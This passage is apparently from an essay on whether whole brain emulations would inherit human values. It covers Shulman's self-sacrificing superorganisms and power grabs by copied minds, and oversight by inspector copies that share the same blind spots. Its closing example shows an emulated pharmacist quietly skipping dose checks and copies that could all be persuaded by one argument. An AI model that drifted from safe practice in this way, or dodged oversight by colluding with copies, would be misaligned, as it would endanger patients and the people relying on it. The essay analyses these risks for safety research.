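| A nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin makes people trust strangers with money | 58 | 677 (Declerck) | no overall effect |
| Testosterone makes it harder to read feelings from people's eyes | 16 women | 643 men (Nadler) | no effect |

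The last comparison is the least direct, because the larger test used men. All four experiments also made small, brief changes in people with normal bodies, so they can't show what would happen to someone who had never had hormones.

Patients with pure autonomic failure are more informative because they gradually lose the nerves that change heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, so their bodies no longer react normally to emotion. In 2004 Hannah Heims, Hugo Critchley and colleagues tested such patients' social and emotional understanding and found that they did about as well as healthy people. The disease usually begins in middle age, after a normal childhood, so the results suggest that adults can keep much of their social understanding without these bodily reactions. They don't show whether a child could acquire it without them.

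People born unable to feel pain come closer to the second case. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues showed 12 of them pictures and videos of people in pain. The patients recognized pain in faces almost as well as others did, but when they saw an injury without a face or a cry, they tended to underestimate how much it hurt. Those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire made better estimates, so some seem to have learned how much injuries hurt without feeling pain themselves. A robot without pain sensors might do the same, although these patients still had their other human feelings.

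Chemistry inside the brain may matter more to moral judgment than signals from the body. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 30 volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of the neuromodulator serotonin. The drug made them less likely to approve of harming one person to save several. The sample was as small as those in the studies that failed to replicate, so the result needs a larger test. If it holds, a model that copied the donor's wiring correctly but got serotonin wrong could make different moral choices from the donor.

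### What the adult copy and the raised emulation would need

A copy of an adult would keep the donor's attachments and the rules of the donor's society, which might not suit the people it met after waking. Its makers would mainly have to get its emotional circuits working. Koenigs's patients were injured as adults, and the injury still changed their moral judgements. If the copy worked at first but people then treated it badly, its conduct might change as a person's would.

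The body is a smaller worry for this version. Evidence from patients with autonomic failure suggests that a crude substitute for the heart and sweat glands might be enough, at least for a while, though none of these patients had lost every bodily signal at once.

An emulation would need the same circuits, and the rules by which they learn, working from the start. It would also need a few people who stayed with it and comforted it when it was distressed. This care would be hard to provide if the emulation ran faster than a human brain. Among the Romanian adoptees, lasting problems became common after six months without proper care. At five times normal speed, an emulation would go through six months in about five weeks, and an engineering team could easily spend that long fixing its cameras.

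The carers would also have to choose what to teach, because no experiment has found a standard of fairness that a human brain develops regardless of the people around it. A child in Lamalera learns from hundreds of people who mostly agree about how to divide a whale. An emulation raised by paid staff in a laboratory would learn from how they treat it and one another.

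## Arguments on whether an emulation would keep human ethics

The argument for expecting human ethics from an emulation is that a faithful copy would reproduce the physical brain state on which a person's values depend. So far as they matter to other people, these values are tendencies, such as keeping a promise when breaking it would be advantageous, or feeling bad after hurting someone. An injury or a drug can change these tendencies by changing the brain. The emulation would therefore start with the original person's values, and nobody would have to define kindness or write it into a program.

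In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon says of emulations, "They have our values." She points out that values differ greatly even among animals and could differ far more among designed minds, so the designers of a powerful AI have a very small target to hit. People who copy a human start close to that target. She adds that this has drawbacks, and shows a picture of marching soldiers.

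Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has argued that emulations are unlikely but probably safer than designed AI, according to AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?*. Someone can agree with this comparison and still think emulations are dangerous.

Schons once had a similar hope, but he writes in Asimov Press that the speed of AI development has made him less sure of it. That suggests emulation may come too late to help, but it doesn't affect the argument that a copy would inherit its donor's values.

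However, the argument applies only to a faithful copy, and only to the values the copy starts with.

### Errors in the copy and the missing body

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists small chemical changes that affect the mind without rewiring the brain. Common antidepressants alter emotional responses, sedatives can stop people from forming memories, and a change of one amino acid in an enzyme that breaks down dopamine affects how people think. It argues that an imperfect upload could easily turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

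One reply is that character survives much disturbance. Millions of people take antidepressants and still keep their promises. But living brains correct many disturbances by themselves. A faulty model might enter states that no living brain can reach, and experience with drugs is weak evidence of how a person would behave in them.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post, adds that modellers will be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. It is much easier to train a component to be useful than to be human. The post describes a hypothetical emulation that matches a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as learning rules that no human brain uses take over. Modellers could instead train the missing parts to imitate the donor's recorded behaviour, but the recordings would cover only some situations. The inheritance argument applies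 only to the parts that were copied, so each part that modellers train instead weakens it.

The body might also matter, since much of everyday ethics concerns sharing food, avoiding pain and looking after the sick. An emulation that never felt hunger or pain might gradually stop treating them as urgent. An adult copy would at least remember them, and the patients with autonomic failure described earlier kept their social understanding after losing many bodily reactions. Losing bodily needs could even help, because someone who needs no food and doesn't age has fewer reasons to cheat. Salamon suggests that emulations might plan further ahead and take fewer risks because they could be immortal.

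### Copying, speed and power

Even perfect copies could produce a society with unfamiliar values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a company might save an emulation at its most alert moment, start a fresh copy of it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. He thinks this could multiply output several times. The company could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

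Most people would object to being deleted, so companies would favour emulations that didn't. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expects free copying to push wages down to the cost of computing, at which point even a modest advantage would let one lineage undercut the others until they could no longer pay for the computing they need to exist.

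For example, suppose half of all emulations accept deletion and half refuse, and the first group grows 10% more each month than the second. After four years, the first group would outnumber the second by 97 to 1 (1.1^48), even though no individual changed its mind.

Some people already hold views that might make them accept deletion. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. He points out that the question was about a person's successor, not other copies living at the same time.

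He also imagines a war in which retaliation would kill 90% of the attacking side. Ordinary people would see this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses from stored copies and might think the attack worthwhile. Salamon suggests the opposite, that emulations would be cautious. Who is right probably depends on whether an emulation cares about its own survival or that of its lineage.

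In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson describes Shulman's paper as another argument for Yudkowsky's view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects many competing clans of copies, most of them descended from a few hundred very productive people. No single clan would control everything, but employers would have chosen the donors mainly for their work.

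Speed could add to an emulation's power. Salamon imagines a country that develops emulations four years before its rivals. If the emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years to work on safety. The hardware described earlier had a limit of about five times normal speed, which would turn four years into 20. Copying makes a bigger difference, because a thousand copies at five times normal speed would do 5,000 years of work in one year.

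AISafety.info lists the corrupting effect of power among the risks, and some experimental evidence supports this. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues had some participants in a money game act as leaders, who could enrich themselves at their group's expense. Leaders took more for themselves when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. Honest people behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

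Other research is more encouraging. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that people who felt more powerful were more selfish only if being moral was less central to their identity. But such experiments involve tiny stakes compared with control over thousands of copies, so they can't show how even a very moral person would handle that control.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the danger probably depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The AI industry has since filled data centres with fast chips, so part of that advantage is gone.

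They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. This would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

If thieves can easily take over other people's computers, a stolen emulation could multiply on them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation openly, but warn that openness might be more dangerous if computers can't be made secure.

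### What operators could change

Operators could keep an emulation's values from drifting by regularly restoring it to an earlier state. Shulman suggests that copies might agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences changed them. A government could use such copies as police officers whose loyalties never changed. He says such a force could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state, depending on who chose the officers.

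Restoring an emulation to an earlier state would also preserve its faults. A person who behaves badly and later regrets it may become better, but an emulation restored to its state from the previous morning would lose what it had learned.

Operators could also edit the brain. Shulman expects most attempts to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports AI safety research, asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. Competing companies would then have a reason to make the change.

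Editing could also make an emulation kinder than its donor. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's motivation systems, thinks that compassion for friends and pleasure in other people's misfortunes depend on separate circuits. If so, operators could strengthen the first and weaken the second. He expects side effects, and says other good and bad impulses may be impossible to separate.

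A ban on resetting and editing emulations, for the ethical reasons that Bradley and Saad give, would protect an emulation's inherited values from changes by its owner. It would also prevent developers from using resets to correct an emulation that had become dangerous.

### Innate drives and the raised emulation

A raised emulation has no adult values to inherit from a donor. At best, it inherits the ability to acquire human values, and Byrnes argues that most of the brain can't provide this ability by itself.

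In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, and he thinks it starts life producing almost random output. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and hormones, and the brainstem below it. Genes largely fix its circuits, which reward or discourage what the rest of the brain does. Squirrels and people have similar learning rules, but a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status because their steering parts reward different things.

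On this account, compassion and a sense of justice also grow, directly or indirectly, from innate rewards. Some innate drives, perhaps including curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence, but Byrnes thinks the social ones are not. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. An emulation could likewise lack these instincts and still do well at school.

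Byrnes applies this to upbringing in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in loving homes, and some of the animals later badly injured someone. He also quotes earlier critics, who argued that a machine built only to make paperclips would still have that goal after a childhood with loving parents. Children become kinder when treated kindly because something in their brains makes them respond that way.

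He adds that teachers control only the emulation's childhood. If it keeps learning, it will keep changing in the outside world, and its habits may come to depend more on its innate drives and circumstances than on its early lessons. He suggests starting from the assumption that childhood hardly matters in the long run, but notes that people from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, that severe neglect does lasting damage, and that a powerful machine might do something irreversible before later experience could change its habits.

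Byrnes's division of the brain is a hypothesis and is probably too sharp. Zador and colleagues describe useful circuits that genes and early development build in the cortex. The two patients with prefrontal damage in infancy grew up in stable homes but never learned normal moral behaviour, so the steering part isn't enough to produce it. Still, the chimpanzee example is hard to answer, because good parents can't supply whatever makes a human child respond to them as it does.

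Simplifying or omitting the hypothalamus and brainstem would therefore be a mistake, but a model could leave out both and still meet the 95% completeness thresholds for a minimal brain emulation. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 690 million neurons outside the cerebral cortex and cerebellum, or 0.8% of the neurons in the human brain. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain only some of these, and they take up roughly 3% of the brain's volume.

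Modellers who left out the brainstem would soon notice that something was wrong, because its circuits keep a person awake and its upper part contains most of the brain's dopamine neurons. They might then write a substitute that supplied waking and reward signals. If the substitute rewarded finished work or satisfied customers, an emulation raised from infancy could grow up caring about those things and treat kindness as a means to them. An adult copy would keep its learned values at first, but the new rewards would gradually reshape them.

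Scanning the steering part along with everything else would be better, but many cells in the hypothalamus communicate through neuropeptides, which wiring diagrams largely miss. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one reader describes the region as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and says researchers carefully study about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Modellers could copy a group without understanding it, but they would find it hard to check the copy.

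Byrnes thinks a loving human family would probably be a suitable upbringing for a machine with the right innate drives. But he says developers could rely on evidence from human children only if the machine were within the normal human range in every respect. An emulation with a robot body and paid staff as parents would fall outside that range. Its developers would need to know how drives and experience combine to produce morality, and Byrnes says no one has yet written the textbook on that subject.

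### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Brain emulation research could also produce dangerous AI before it produced an emulation. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares designing human-level AI from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and emulating a particular person. Eth reports Nick Bostrom's view that AI based loosely on the brain is the least safe of the three. It would be messier than a system designed from scratch, and so harder to align. Unlike an emulation, it might also lack human motives. Engineers who had worked out how the cortex learns could build a machine that learned like a person and give it any reward they chose.

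*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be roughly aligned with human values and could be very helpful. Its main argument is that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, because AI companies would use the partial results. The post mentions a company called Flourish, which has $500 million in funding and a neuroscientist who hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm". The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

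One commenter on the post replied that AI companies are improving their systems quickly, so leaks from brain research would make little difference. The author answered that this undermines the case for emulation too. If an emulation could do something important that existing AI can't, researchers would probably have put part of that ability into a computer before finishing the emulation.

How much emulation research would leak to AI developers probably depends on the kind of research. Wiley reports that Sandberg and Koene concluded it might not help those developers much. Wiley's own explanation is that emulation may depend less on understanding the brain's algorithms than on reproducing the low-level workings of neurons. The commenter who described the hypothalamus makes a similar case about brain maps. A map of the cortex shows what an animal has learned but not how it learns, and thousands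 of earlier studies already cover the cortex in detail. Maps of the hypothalamus could show how social drives work, which would help safety more than it would help AI developers. Research on update rules seems the most likely to leak something dangerous, but an emulation needs those rules to learn.

According to AISafety.info, Bostrom argues that a successful emulation would be followed by a second and possibly dangerous change, from emulated brains to designed AI, because designed AI would be more efficient. Salamon also expects emulated researchers to design such AI faster than biological ones could. She still thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, because people could prepare for minds they already partly understand.

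### Whether human ethics would be enough

Even a perfect, unedited copy would have the ethics of one person from one society, and the ultimatum games showed how widely societies differ on something as simple as dividing money. Many respected people in the eighteenth century owned slaves and thought this acceptable. A faithful emulation of one of them would have thought so too, and regular resets could have preserved that view for centuries.

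Intelligence does not guarantee good ethics either. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, by all accounts a kind person, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for racist eugenics.

People also behave well partly because others can stop them. A person who turns cruel still has to sleep, grows old, and faces neighbours and courts. At the workshop that Wiley describes, Koene worried that a single bad person could become all-powerful after being uploaded. Even ordinary selfishness might cause harm if the emulation had that much power.

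Supporters of emulation can reply that people will build powerful machines anyway, and that a machine with ordinary human faults is better than one with unknown goals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes this, arguing that developers can inspect and test language models more thoroughly than they could a copied brain, and that even a perfect copy might become untrustworthy in the strange circumstances of an emulation. Developers do have more practice with language models, but people have thousands of years of experience with human motives, and some of it would apply to an emulation.

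The first proposed safeguard is the choice of donor. Shulman recommends careful selection, testing and cultivation of the first emulations. A long record of honesty when it was against the donor's interests would be better evidence than an interview, and DeCelles's results suggest looking for people to whom morality is central. But scanning destroys the brain, so developers could choose only among people willing to undergo it, who may be unusual in other ways. Using donors from several societies would reduce dependence on any one person's judgement.

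Emulations could also check one another. Shulman proposes inspection teams of copies from rival lineages, each able to raise an alarm. Their messages would be short and public, so the inspectors couldn't easily conspire in code.

Running emulations at normal human speed would give supervisors time to notice problems and object. But the same work would cost about five times as much as at the hardware's top speed, so a company with competitors would be under pressure to run them faster.

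### The same donor copied in three ways

Suppose that Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, once reported a friend for stealing drugs. After her death, the hospital uses an emulation of her to control its supply of a scarce medicine.

If the copy is faithful, the hospital gets roughly the same worker it had in Ruth. When a manager asks the copy to move a rich patient up the list, it refuses, as Ruth would have done. Loneliness or resentment of its work may change its character over the years, but they might have changed Ruth's too.

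In a second copy, the update rules contain a mistake that halves the effect of bad experiences on learning. The copy sometimes skips a second check of a dose. The time saved produces a learning signal of +0.4. The guilt that follows would produce −0.6 in Ruth, for a total of −0.2, so the habit would weaken. In the copy, guilt produces only −0.3, for a total of +0.1, so the habit grows. If a synapse's weight starts at 1 and changes by 0.01 per unit of signal, after 200 such occasions it would be 0.6 in Ruth and 1.2 in the copy.

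On the first day, the two would give the same answers to every question about patient safety. Months later, the copy might still say sincerely that second checks are important. The hospital would be more likely to find the fault by having the copy play simple games with gains and losses, then comparing how fast it learned from each with Ruth's results from before her death.

Suppose the hospital's owners run a thousand faithful copies of Ruth at five times normal speed and put them in charge of medicine for a whole country. At the rental price given earlier, this would cost about $350 billion a year. Suppose also that in each year of experience, Ruth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to abuse her position. Over a 20-year career, her risk would be about 2%. Together, the copies would accumulate 5,000 years of experience in one calendar year. If their risks were independent, the chance that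 at least one started to abuse its position that year would be 99.3%.

The other copies might well report it, since Ruth reported her friend. But copies are poor at catching mistakes they share. If two pharmacists each independently miss one error in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two copies fresh from the same saved state would tend to miss the same errors, so the second might catch almost nothing that the first missed. Their risks of going wrong wouldn't be independent either, because a criminal who found an argument that persuaded one fresh copy to release the medicine could use it on all thousand.
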